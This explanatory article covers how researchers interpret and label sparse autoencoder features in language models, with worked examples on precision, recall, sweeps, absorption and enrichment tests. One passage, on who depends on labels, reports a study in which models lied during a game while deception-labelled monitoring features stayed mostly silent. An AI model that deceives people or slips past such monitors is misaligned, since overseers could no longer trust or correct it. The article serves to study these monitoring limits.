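# Interpreting and labelling sparse features in neural networks from mixed evidence

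## What a sparse feature is and what a label claims

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which may contain thousands or millions. Researchers call each direction in the set a feature (some papers say "latent"). Training gives a feature a number but no name, so someone, now usually a language model, looks at the inputs that activate it and writes a short label, such as "apologies" or "Arabic script". The label stands for a longer account, called the interpretation, of when the feature is active, how it affects the network's output, and where the account stops holding.

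The underlying idea is older than language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that it works on a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and most later practice is based on that work.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

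A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, one per neuron. For a language model the input is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The obvious way to read the list would be to find out what each neuron responds to, and this mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022): a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap. (The literature uses "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for a unit that the autoencoder learns. Keeping "property" for the one and "feature" for the other avoids a good deal of confusion.)

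*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two neurons. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). Neither neuron represents a single colour, and the first has the value −1/2 for both green and blue. A colour can still be recovered by multiplying the activity by that colour's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. For red, this gives 1 when the input is red and −1/2 when it is green or blue. The −1/2 is interference, caused by the overlap between directions, and discarding negative values removes it. When red and green are both present, the activity is (1/2, √3/2) and the calculation gives 1/2 for each, which is weaker but still correct. When all three are present, the activity is (0, 0) and the colours can't be recovered.

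So the scheme works only while few properties are present at once. This is roughly true of text, where each sentence is about very few of the things it could be about. When few properties are present at once, the number a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

A neuron can have mixed responses without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this happens when directions do not overlap but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. The difference hardly matters for labelling, because in both cases the neuron is the wrong unit and one has to look for directions.

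### The autoencoder

Write x for the activity of the layer on one input. The encoder gives every feature i a number, its activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the activations:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and c is a constant. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on activation:

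‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The penalty pushes most activations to zero. Other designs do this differently, for instance by keeping only the k largest activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these designs.

In an invented example, a layer has three neurons, its autoencoder has six features and c = 0, and the encoder turns x = (0.5, 2.6, 1.0) into the code (0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0.5). Only features 2, 5 and 6 are active, and their directions are d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and d₆ = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Multiplying these by 2, 1 and 0.5 and adding the results gives x̂ = (0.4, 2.6, 1.1), with a squared error of 0.02. The activation of feature 5 could have come from weights e₅ = (0, 0, 1.5) and offset −0.5, since 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1. Here e₅ and d₅ point in different directions. The encoder weights and offset determine when a feature is active, while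 the decoder direction determines what it contributes to x̂, and much of the trouble with labels comes from this difference.

A feature fires on an input when its activation exceeds zero, or another threshold if the researcher states one. Its density is the share of inputs or tokens on which it fires. Density is usually very low in practice. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them fired on a token. A dead feature never fires on a large sample, so there are no firings from which to write a label. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of ten million tokens and found that about 65 per cent of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead, compared with 2 per cent in one with a million features.

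At the other end, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense features as those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from a layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Hardly any dense features came back, which suggests that the originals had captured something in the model and were not just artifacts of training. Some dense features track the position of a token in its sentence. Another seems to follow casino facts in one text and healthcare in another, and it is hard to see what fixed label would suit it.

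### Four claims in one label

Suppose a feature browser lists a feature as "apologies". A reader could take that word to mean any of the following.

1. Precision: when the feature fires, an apology is present.
2. Recall: when an apology is present, the feature fires.
3. Effect: changing the feature's activation changes the output in a related way, for instance by making the model apologise.
4. Reliance: on ordinary inputs, the model's output depends on this feature.

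In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 sentences contain an apology, and a feature labelled "apology" fires on 400 sentences, 380 of which contain one. Precision, the share of sentences on which the feature fires that contain an apology, is 380/400, or 95 per cent. Recall, the share of sentences containing an apology on which it fires, is 380/1,000, or 38 per cent. Density, the share of all sentences on which it fires, is 0.4 per cent. Anyone who looks only at sentences on which the feature fires will find the label excellent and cannot notice the other 620 apologies. Templeton and colleagues tested effect and precision, which they called "specificity". They left recall, which they called "sensitivity", to later work because they had no good way to produce unbiased test texts.

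Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features fire on texts similar to those that activate them. They gave a language model passages on which a feature fires, asked for similar new ones, and counted how often the feature fired on those. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (6 per cent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts on which features failed to fire as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine firing examples. The 6 per cent figure may understate the problem, because the study first excluded almost four fifths of the sampled features, including all the rare ones. It also measured each feature against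 its own examples, which is a more lenient test than measuring it against a loosely worded label.

A feature that fires on every polite sentence has high recall but low precision for "apologies", because it fires on all the apologies but also on many thank-yous. If 10,000 of the invented sentences are polite and 1,000 of those are apologies, its recall is 100 per cent and its precision is 10 per cent.

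A feature with perfect precision and recall might still have no effect on the model's output. Precision and recall describe the encoder, whereas the effect depends on the decoder direction and how later layers use it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prompt Gemma-2-9B with "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked features for this kind of task by how their activations varied with the model's answers. Ablating the top-ranked feature (setting it to zero) barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues say they picked this example after the fact, so it illustrates the gap between ranking and effect but doesn't measure it. Their main argument is a proof. Ordinary inputs show how the output varies only along the directions in which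 activations ordinarily vary. Two networks could give the same outputs on all such inputs and still respond differently when activations are changed in some other direction, so in general activation data can't determine what an intervention will do, however much is collected.

Conversely, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that a decoder direction can match a property almost perfectly while the encoder never fires when the property is present. Adding such a direction for apologies to the model's activity (steering) might well produce apologies. The feature would have an effect but no recall. The model could not be relying on it in those cases, because its activation is already zero and removing it would change nothing.

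Effect and reliance are easy to confuse because testing either one requires an intervention. Steering often uses activations far above anything that occurs naturally. Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation before the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A response to such a strong intervention doesn't show whether the feature matters at ordinary strength. A model can also rely on a feature that has no effect when steered alone. For example, it might need both the "apologies" feature and some sign of fault before it says sorry. Ablating the feature would then stop the apology, but steering it alone would not start one.

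### Polysemanticity, splitting and absorption

Three known defects of sparse autoencoders bear on these claims, and they do not all damage the same one.

A neuron or feature is polysemantic if it responds to several largely unrelated properties. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a feature that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the robots in the Transformers films. Polysemanticity reduces a label's precision, because if the label names only one of these properties, many firings will lack it.

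Feature splitting occurs when a property that has one feature in a small autoencoder has several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. It can lower the recall of a broad label, but does little harm if the researcher notices and labels the narrower features. In an autoencoder with 512 features, Peng and colleagues found a good "starts with a" feature, which fired on 96 per cent of inputs with the prefix "ab", 88 per cent with "ap" and 99 per cent with "as". With 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent fired on only 24, 34 and 39 per cent, and separate features covered the two-letter prefixes. With 131,072 features, there was again a general feature, which fired on 95, 93 and 98 per cent. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use more features per input, so splitting may be partly due to an overly strict limit on how many features can be active. It is unclear how widely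 this result applies, since Tian and colleagues, using other models and another measure, found that average recall fell as autoencoders grew.

In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature fires there and also supplies the general direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* after finding a "starts with S" feature that did not fire on the word "short". A separate "short" feature fired instead, and ablating it did by far the most damage to the model's ability to name the first letter.

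The penalty in the training objective causes this gap. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing the word "short" with both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions rebuilds exactly the same activity with a penalty of about 1.41λ, because the sum has length √2. Training therefore favours the gap whenever one property always implies another.

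Absorption leaves precision intact but lowers recall, and the firing examples don't show which tokens the feature misses. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95 per cent of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. Absorption can also make a test of reliance misleading. If the "starts with S" feature misses the word "short", a researcher who ablated it there would see no change and might conclude that the model makes no use of first letters.

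### Who depends on labels

Most people look at features through browsers such as Neuronpedia, a website that shows passages on which each feature fires, the words its direction makes more or less likely, and a histogram of its activations. Users search by label, so a wrong label can lead them to the wrong feature, and a feature whose label is too narrow may not appear in relevant searches.

Relying on labels is riskier for auditors, who check a model for dangerous behaviour. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had models play a game in which they lied, and monitored features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The labels may fairly describe how the features respond to text about deception, but the features had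 poor recall for the model's own deception. An auditor who treated their inactivity as evidence of honesty would have cleared a lying model.

Scientific users mostly need precision and recall. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher does not know in advance which concept to look for, such as when asking what makes readers click on a headline or what in a patient's notes predicts an outcome. In that setting, the label is the hypothesis. If a feature that predicts clicks is labelled "surprise" but fires on question marks, the follow-up experiment will test surprise rather than question marks.

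## Sweeping the full range of a feature's activations

An activation sweep records a feature's activations over their whole range, including the inputs on which it does not fire. This guards against mislabelling, because a researcher who reads only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can easily label it "surprise" when it actually fires on question marks. The inputs are usually ordinary data, such as a large body of text, but a researcher can also write them and change one thing at a time.

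### Sweeping a corpus

The first step is to choose a corpus. A sweep cannot reveal a kind of input that the corpus lacks, so the corpus should resemble the data people will apply the label to. It also has to be large, because a feature with a density of 0.001 per cent fires only about 20 times in two million tokens. Tian and colleagues, who used a corpus of that size, dropped every feature for which they could not find 15 firing examples. It is also wise to hold back some text for testing the label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) wrote labels from one set of Wikipedia articles and tested them on another. Each set had about 500,000 tokens, and they trained the autoencoder on neither.

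Next, the researcher runs the model and the autoencoder over the corpus and stores every activation above zero, along with the token, its position and the surrounding passage. The passage should be long. When Tian and colleagues cut theirs to ten tokens on either side of the firing token, many features no longer fired, presumably because they depended on earlier text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept only the highest activation in each document. That is enough for finding documents on a topic, but it loses the token on which the feature fired, which is often the best clue that a label is wrong.

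The third step is to set the firing threshold. Zero is the default, but Templeton and colleagues doubted that very weak activations mean much and noted that rounding them down to zero can make a feature more specific without much harm to the reconstruction. Raising the threshold lowers recall, however. As an invented example, suppose a feature fires on 2,000 tokens of a corpus, with a highest activation of 12, and a reader checks which firings concern coffee.

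| Activation (invented) | Firings | Share about coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1,500 | 20% |
| 3 to 6 | 350 | 60% |
| 6 to 9 | 120 | 95% |
| 9 to 12 | 30 | 100% |

With a threshold of zero, 654 of the feature's 2,000 firings are on coffee tokens, so the label "coffee" has a precision of 33 per cent. Raising the threshold to 3 increases precision to 71 per cent but excludes 300 of the 654 coffee tokens. Either threshold is reasonable, so a precision figure means little without its threshold.

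Reading all 2,000 passages is impractical, so the fourth step is to sample from each band of activation strength. If the reader takes 25 passages from each band in the table and averages them equally, the estimated precision is 69 per cent, about twice the true figure, because the strong bands contain few firings but count as much as the others. The average has to weight each band by its number of firings. Quartiles need no weighting, since each holds a quarter of the firings, but here the top quartile would contain everything above 3, and a small sample might miss the strongest 30. Delisle and Tan made a sensible compromise by taking up to ten of the strongest examples and then five from each quartile.

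The last step is to add inputs on which the feature does not fire. Randomly selected inputs show whether the label excludes ordinary text, but this is an easy test, since almost any label related to drinks will separate coffee passages from a random sample of an encyclopedia. A harder test uses near misses, which resemble the firing inputs but do not make the feature fire. Delisle and Tan found near misses automatically by selecting passages on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fired but the one under study did not. They then had a language model predict from each label whether the feature would fire, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For 100 random features of the model Gemma-2-9B, the average score was 0.83 against random text and 0.68 against near misses, which suggests that many labels that had looked good described only the general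 subject.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Feature browsers usually show the strongest examples first, and many labels come from these alone. In the invented table, the top 30 passages are all about coffee and make up 1.5 per cent of the firings.

Templeton and colleagues measured how the fit of a label changes with activation strength. For each of four features, they sampled about 1,000 activations and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each passage matched the label. Passages with strong activations all matched well, and the match got worse as activations weakened. At low strength, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure fired on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The team had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so labels probably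 fit a typical feature less well.

A feature's weak activations may fit its label less well than its strong ones for several reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the property is present, or the feature might fire strongly on central cases and weakly on related ones. The weak activations might also come from interference between overlapping directions or from flaws in the autoencoder, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strength. The label should be broader if the weak activations are related cases, but the threshold should be higher if they are interference. Reading the weakly activating examples helps distinguish the two, because related cases have something in common and examples caused by interference mostly don't.

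Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weak activations, since the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That reasoning is fair if the label describes the feature's effect, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the feature as a detector and will mostly see weak activations.

Random sampling has the opposite fault. Jiang and colleagues wrote labels by giving a language model ten random phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. With the invented table, seven or eight of the ten firing phrases would come from the weakest band, and there would be about a one in seven chance of including any from the strongest. The model's input would be mostly noise and might not yield a label, which is the reason for sampling by band.

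### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how far published labels can be trusted. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 and Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had already labelled the features.

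One feature in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffee" and "coffin". An intervention supported the interpretation that the feature tracks this token. Given the start of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the unmodified model wrote about a coffin. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model used other words instead, such as "casket". So the feature affects a piece of spelling, and the model can still express the idea without it. Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

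Such a label can arise because coffee is a much more common subject than coffins in most text, so a list of firing examples may well contain no coffins. More examples of the same sort would only make the wrong label seem better supported. A near miss that shares the spelling but has a different meaning exposes the mistake.

A third feature's label, "References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was too narrow in meaning. The feature fires on the word "exposure" in those contexts, and equally in text about a photographer adjusting a camera. Suppressing it also removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography.

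Other features passed, including one in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fires on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in English, and in the same contexts in German and Japanese, although it misses "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum fluctuations in a vacuum to a man sipping a cappuccino, and the feature's average and maximum activation rose at each level. A reader could not tell from the two coffee labels that this feature tracks a subject while the other tracks a fragment of a word. Ronge and colleagues chose which cases to include, so their study does not show how common the bad ones are.

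The same researchers list six features that fire on more than 90 per cent of tokens. One of them, with a density of 96.67 per cent, has the label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". This label cannot fit most of the tokens the feature fires on, because a label's precision is at most p/D, where p is the share of all tokens that have the labelled property and D is the feature's density. Even if 1 per cent of all tokens were about climate change, which is a generous estimate, the label's precision could not exceed about 1 per cent. The label may describe the strongest activations correctly, but it gives almost no information about the rest. Ronge and colleagues call activations of this kind spurious. That may go too far, given the evidence from Sun and colleagues that some dense features track something real, such as position in a sentence.

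### Varying the input systematically

A corpus contains only what people happened to write, so it lacks most of the comparisons researchers would like to make. Researchers can construct these comparisons by writing a template with one open slot, filling the slot with different words, and recording the feature's activation on every token. They then keep the words fixed and vary the template.

Ronge and colleagues did this on a small scale with three coffee features. The one labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires after "drank" and after "cup of", in "cup of poison" as well as "cup of coffee", but not on "coffee" alone. It depends on the surrounding phrase and hardly at all on the word that completes it, which is the reverse of what its label suggests. A feature for "topics related to coffee" fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa",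 so it depends on context in the way its label implies. The layer-18 feature for mentions of coffee fires on the word regardless of context.

A feature may fire on only one token of the inserted word, so every token needs to be checked. The tokenizer splits "cappuccino" into several tokens, and all the coffee features that respond to this word fire only on "app". Someone who recorded just the last token would conclude that none of them responds to cappuccino.

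Changing one thing at a time can also broaden a label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. That example alone could have suggested the label "typing mistakes". But the feature did not fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, and it did fire on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was specific to neither typing mistakes in general nor Python. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so it was not limited to misspellings. They settled on the label "errors in code", though they suspected that other features cover other kinds of error.

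Running the same inputs through several features shows whether their labels mark real differences. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases specific to its label, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". If the labels were good, each set should have activated its own feature more strongly than the other four. Two of the five sets did.

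Varying a quantity in the input produces a response curve, a plot of the feature's activation against that quantity. For example, a hypothetical feature labelled "fever" could be tested on the template "The patient's temperature was 36 °C", with the number raised one degree at a time. Suppose the activation is 0 at 36 and 37, 1.5 at 38, 2.9 at 39, and 3.0 from 40 to 42. This curve has a threshold near the usual limit for fever and then levels off, as expected of a feature for fever as a category. A steady rise over the whole range would suggest that the feature measures temperature, and a single peak at 40 would suggest that it responds to that numeral. The corpus examples that activate the feature most strongly would look much the same in all three cases, since all would be reports of high fever.

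Even if the curve has the right shape, the feature may be responding to the numerals rather than the temperature, so the researcher should repeat the sweep in Fahrenheit. A fever feature should now begin to fire at about 100, and should not fire at 39. The same method works for other kinds of model. For example, one could vary the length of a repeated stretch in a protein sequence, or the distance between a robot's gripper and an object. The main weakness is that the inputs are artificial. An input that would never occur in practice may produce an activation that never occurs either, so it is best to check that ordinary data contain similar inputs.

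### Measuring feature sensitivity

Templates test only the variations that the researcher thinks of. To measure a feature's sensitivity, Tian and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts like those on which the feature fires. For each feature, they gave the model the ten passages with the highest activations and five more sampled with a preference for strong activations. The model then wrote ten new texts, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of these on which it fires.

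The team gave the model no description of the feature, because with one, a low score could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the description is bad. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the feature less likely to fire, apparently because such descriptions were often too general.

The human judges found the new texts almost as close to the originals as genuine examples were. They never rated a text written for another feature as more than weakly related, so their ratings were not just generous. The language model also did not merely copy its examples, since a new text and an original shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent for two originals.

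Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. These averages should be compared with caution because the preliminary filters removed about half of the features at the smaller size and far more at the larger, so the remaining features may be of different kinds. In the autoencoder that the team examined most closely, which has about a million features, sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06) and only a weak one with an automatic interpretability score (0.24). The sensitivity scores are also based mostly on the examples that activate each feature most strongly. A feature that fires on every obvious apology but few subtle ones could still score close to 1.

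### The fixed budget of TopK autoencoders

One cause of low sensitivity is how some autoencoders choose their active features. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest, and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the k. Whether a feature fires therefore depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. For example, if k = 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 4.1, 2.02 and 2.00, the third feature fires with an activation of 2.02. If a slight change of wording lowers its score to 1.99, below the fourth feature's, its activation drops to zero, although the evidence for the property has barely changed.

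Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how much this matters. They paraphrased texts on which a feature fired and counted how often the feature still fired. To separate the effect of the budget from that of autoencoder size, they trained autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2 with every combination of three sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three budgets (32, 64 and 128), three times each. For rare features, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497 as the budget grew. Autoencoder size made a difference of about two percentage points, with no clear trend. Common features remained much more stable when size and budget grew together.

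This happens because scores crowd together near the cutoff. The lowest score kept and the highest score excluded differed by less than 0.01 on 10 per cent of inputs with a budget of 32, and on 54 per cent with a budget of 128. When the input was paraphrased, features with scores closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest from it. Reconstruction improved as the budget grew, so choosing an autoencoder by its reconstruction error would have meant choosing the less reliable one.

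Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. On texts used during development, it added 1.7 points in a Qwen model and nothing in Gemma-2-9B, where fewer features were near the cutoff to begin with.

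These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity and that autoencoders with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. The choice of examples may partly explain the conflict. Tian's team relied mainly on the strongest activations, which tend to lie far from any cutoff, whereas Huang and colleagues counted features that had only just passed the cutoff. The GPT-2 study also averaged the model's activity over a whole text before applying the autoencoder, and its "rare" features fire on 0.5 to 5 per cent of these averages. In the largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, a non-dead feature fires on fewer than 0.003 per cent of tokens on average. The methods differ too much for either set of findings to refute the other.

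In a TopK autoencoder, a feature's activation can be zero even when its score is not. A sweep should therefore record how far each score lies above or below the cutoff, and a score just below the cutoff should not count as evidence against a label.

### Beginning-of-text tokens and massive activations

Many language models place a special marker before the first word of every text. Ronge and colleagues list eight features whose highest recorded activation occurs only on this marker. The feature for "monetary values and financial information" reaches 156 there, and one for "occurrences of the word 'this'" reaches 245. Such features can activate orders of magnitude more strongly on the marker than on ordinary text.

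This ruins any sweep that defines its bands as fractions of the maximum. If the monetary feature never exceeded 10 on ordinary text (an invented figure), all of its ordinary activations would fall in the lowest quarter of the range, and the upper three quarters would contain only the marker. Removing the marker and recomputing the bands fixes this. The label may still be right for the rest of the range. When the researchers amplified this feature and one for weight loss, the model's output in many cases changed as the labels suggest, though somewhat erratically.

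Delisle and Tan trace a related and more serious problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values that a model produces at a few tokens, often the first. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values are so large that a single direction accounts for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of all the variation in activity. An autoencoder has to reproduce this direction to achieve a low error, and it can do so in endlessly many ways. Call the direction v, and let u be any direction perpendicular to it. Two features with the directions

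d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

add up to 2 cos θ · v, because the parts along u cancel. If both have the activation a/(2 cos θ), they reproduce the activity a·v exactly, for any angle θ below 90 degrees and any choice of u. The TopK objective has no reason to prefer one pair to another, so each training run finds its own solution.

The features that share this task make up about 1 per cent of the living features, between 38 and 106 in each autoencoder. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, at most 2.6 per cent of them reappeared, compared with roughly half or more of all living features. At tokens with massive activations, features at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction took up about 63 of the 64 available places in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A feature that describes the content of such a token therefore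 has little chance to fire there, so its absence is not evidence about the content.

Labels for these features are also poor. Delisle and Tan had a language model label the 100 features in GPT-2 whose removal did the most damage, a group that these artefacts dominate. The labels scored 0.47 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, while labels for random features scored 0.75. When the two language models that wrote and tested the labels swapped roles, the scores were 0.67 and 0.71, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller. Many researchers start with the most influential features, which are likely to be the ones least worth labelling.

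Leaving out the first position helps only in some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97 per cent to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 4 per cent in GPT-2, but the share was still 92 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more dependable check is to compute the dominant direction and exclude features whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with it. This excluded between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent of living features. Several public collections of autoencoders exclude special tokens or rescale the activity beforehand, which reduces the problem.

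Published accounts disagree on whether Llama Scope, the collection with the coffee features, was trained on the beginning-of-text marker. Ronge and colleagues state that its training texts included the marker, but Delisle and Tan list it among the collections that exclude start tokens. If Delisle and Tan are correct, the enormous values on the marker are the encoder's response to an input it was not trained on, and they carry no information about what the features mean.

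### Errors that a sweep reveals and errors that it cannot

Some labelling errors can be detected by examining the full range of a feature's activations and including near misses. Signs of these errors include weak activations on text without the named property, a firing density far above the property's frequency, a maximum activation on a special token, and activation on every word with a certain spelling.

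A sweep does not reveal some other errors. If every mention of inflation in a corpus comes with a percentage sign, the sweep looks the same whether the feature fires on inflation or on the sign. Only a second autoencoder can show that a feature is an accident of one training run. Low recall can also go undetected, because the sensitivity test starts from the feature's own examples. Activations alone also don't show whether the model uses the feature; testing that requires an intervention like the one on the "coff" feature.

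## Testing which properties are over-represented when the feature fires

A sweep records where a feature fires. If the inputs also carry annotations, such as the subject of a passage or the pathway of a gene, a researcher can count how often each property occurs among the firings and compare that with its rate in all the data. A property that is more common among the firings is enriched, which makes it a candidate for the label. Counting is much faster than reading and can cover thousands of features and properties. But a property can be clearly enriched and still be absent from most of the firings.

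### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, a researcher divides a corpus into 10,000 windows of text to test whether a feature is related to medicines. The feature fires on 200 windows, 500 windows name a medicine, and 60 windows are in both groups.

| Invented counts | Names a medicine | Names none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Feature does not fire | 440 | 9,360 | 9,800 |
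| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If the feature had nothing to do with medicines, about 5 per cent of its firings would fall on windows that name one, as in the corpus as a whole. That makes an expected overlap of 200 × 500 / 10,000 = 10 windows. The lift is the observed overlap divided by the expected one, or equivalently the precision divided by the property's overall rate:

lift = (60/200) / (500/10,000) = 30% / 5% = 6

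The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. Among the firings, the odds of finding a medicine are 60 to 140, or 0.43. Among the other windows, they are 440 to 9,360, or 0.047.

odds ratio = (60 × 9,360) / (140 × 440) ≈ 9.1

The rates are 30 per cent and 4.5 per cent, which differ by a factor of 6.7, so the odds ratio does not mean "nine times as likely". Unlike the lift, the odds ratio stays about the same when firing windows and other windows are sampled at different rates. A researcher who annotates by hand might read all 200 firing windows and only 200 of the others, about nine of which would name a medicine. The odds ratio from these 400 windows is still about 9.1, but the lift drops to 1.7 because firing windows now make up half of the sample, which raises the overall rate to 17 per cent.

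Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large an overlap. Imagine scattering the 200 firings at random over the 10,000 windows. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(10,000, 200) ways to place the firings, and in C(500, k) × C(9,500, 200 − k) of them exactly k firings land on a medicine. The probability of an overlap of k is therefore

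P(k) = C(500, k) × C(9,500, 200 − k) / C(10,000, 200)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The one-sided p-value is the sum of P(k) from k = 60 to 200. The distribution has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3, so an overlap of 60 is more than 16 standard deviations above the mean. The p-value is about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

So the association is certain, but "medicines" would still be the wrong name for most of what the feature does. Of the 200 windows where it fires, 140 name no medicine, so its precision is 30 per cent. Its recall is 12 per cent. The feature might respond to medical writing in general, or to something else that often accompanies medicines. A smaller p-value would not make the label better, because p-values shrink as the data grow. In a hypothetical corpus a hundred times as large, an overlap of 1,150 windows where chance predicts 1,000 would have a p-value of around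 one in a million, but a lift of only 1.15 and a precision below 6 per cent.

### Why a high lift can go with a low precision

Su, Li and Wu (2026), in *MICE*, applied lift to a model of mouse behaviour trained on the tracked positions of the animals' body parts. The model has 16 internal units, called latents, which combine information about all the mice in a clip. Although these are not sparse autoencoder features, lift is calculated in the same way. For each latent, Su and colleagues compared the behaviours in the 100 tokens with the highest activation against those in the whole test set. Each token is a group of three consecutive video frames. On a dataset of mouse pairs, attack made up 4.97 per cent of all tokens and 54 per cent of the top 100 for latent 3, a lift of 10.86.

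They also point out that the lift of a property with overall rate P cannot exceed 1/P, because precision cannot exceed 1. In their second dataset, attack makes up 2.6 per cent of tokens and could reach a lift of 38.5, while the catch-all class "other" makes up 70.7 per cent and cannot exceed 1.41. Ranking candidate labels by lift therefore favours rare properties. One latent in that dataset has a lift of 9.85 for rearing (a mouse standing on its hind legs), yet only 18 of its top hundred tokens show rearing and 70 are "other".

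A latent can also have a low lift when nearly all of its strongest tokens share a property. In the mouse-pair dataset, "other" makes up 59.5 per cent of tokens, and eight latents favour it with lifts between 1.26 and 1.68. These lifts are far below 10.86 because the maximum possible lift for "other" is 1/0.595 = 1.68. For the latent that reaches 1.68, practically all of the hundred strongest tokens are "other", which makes it the purest of the latents, although "other" is hardly a useful name for it.

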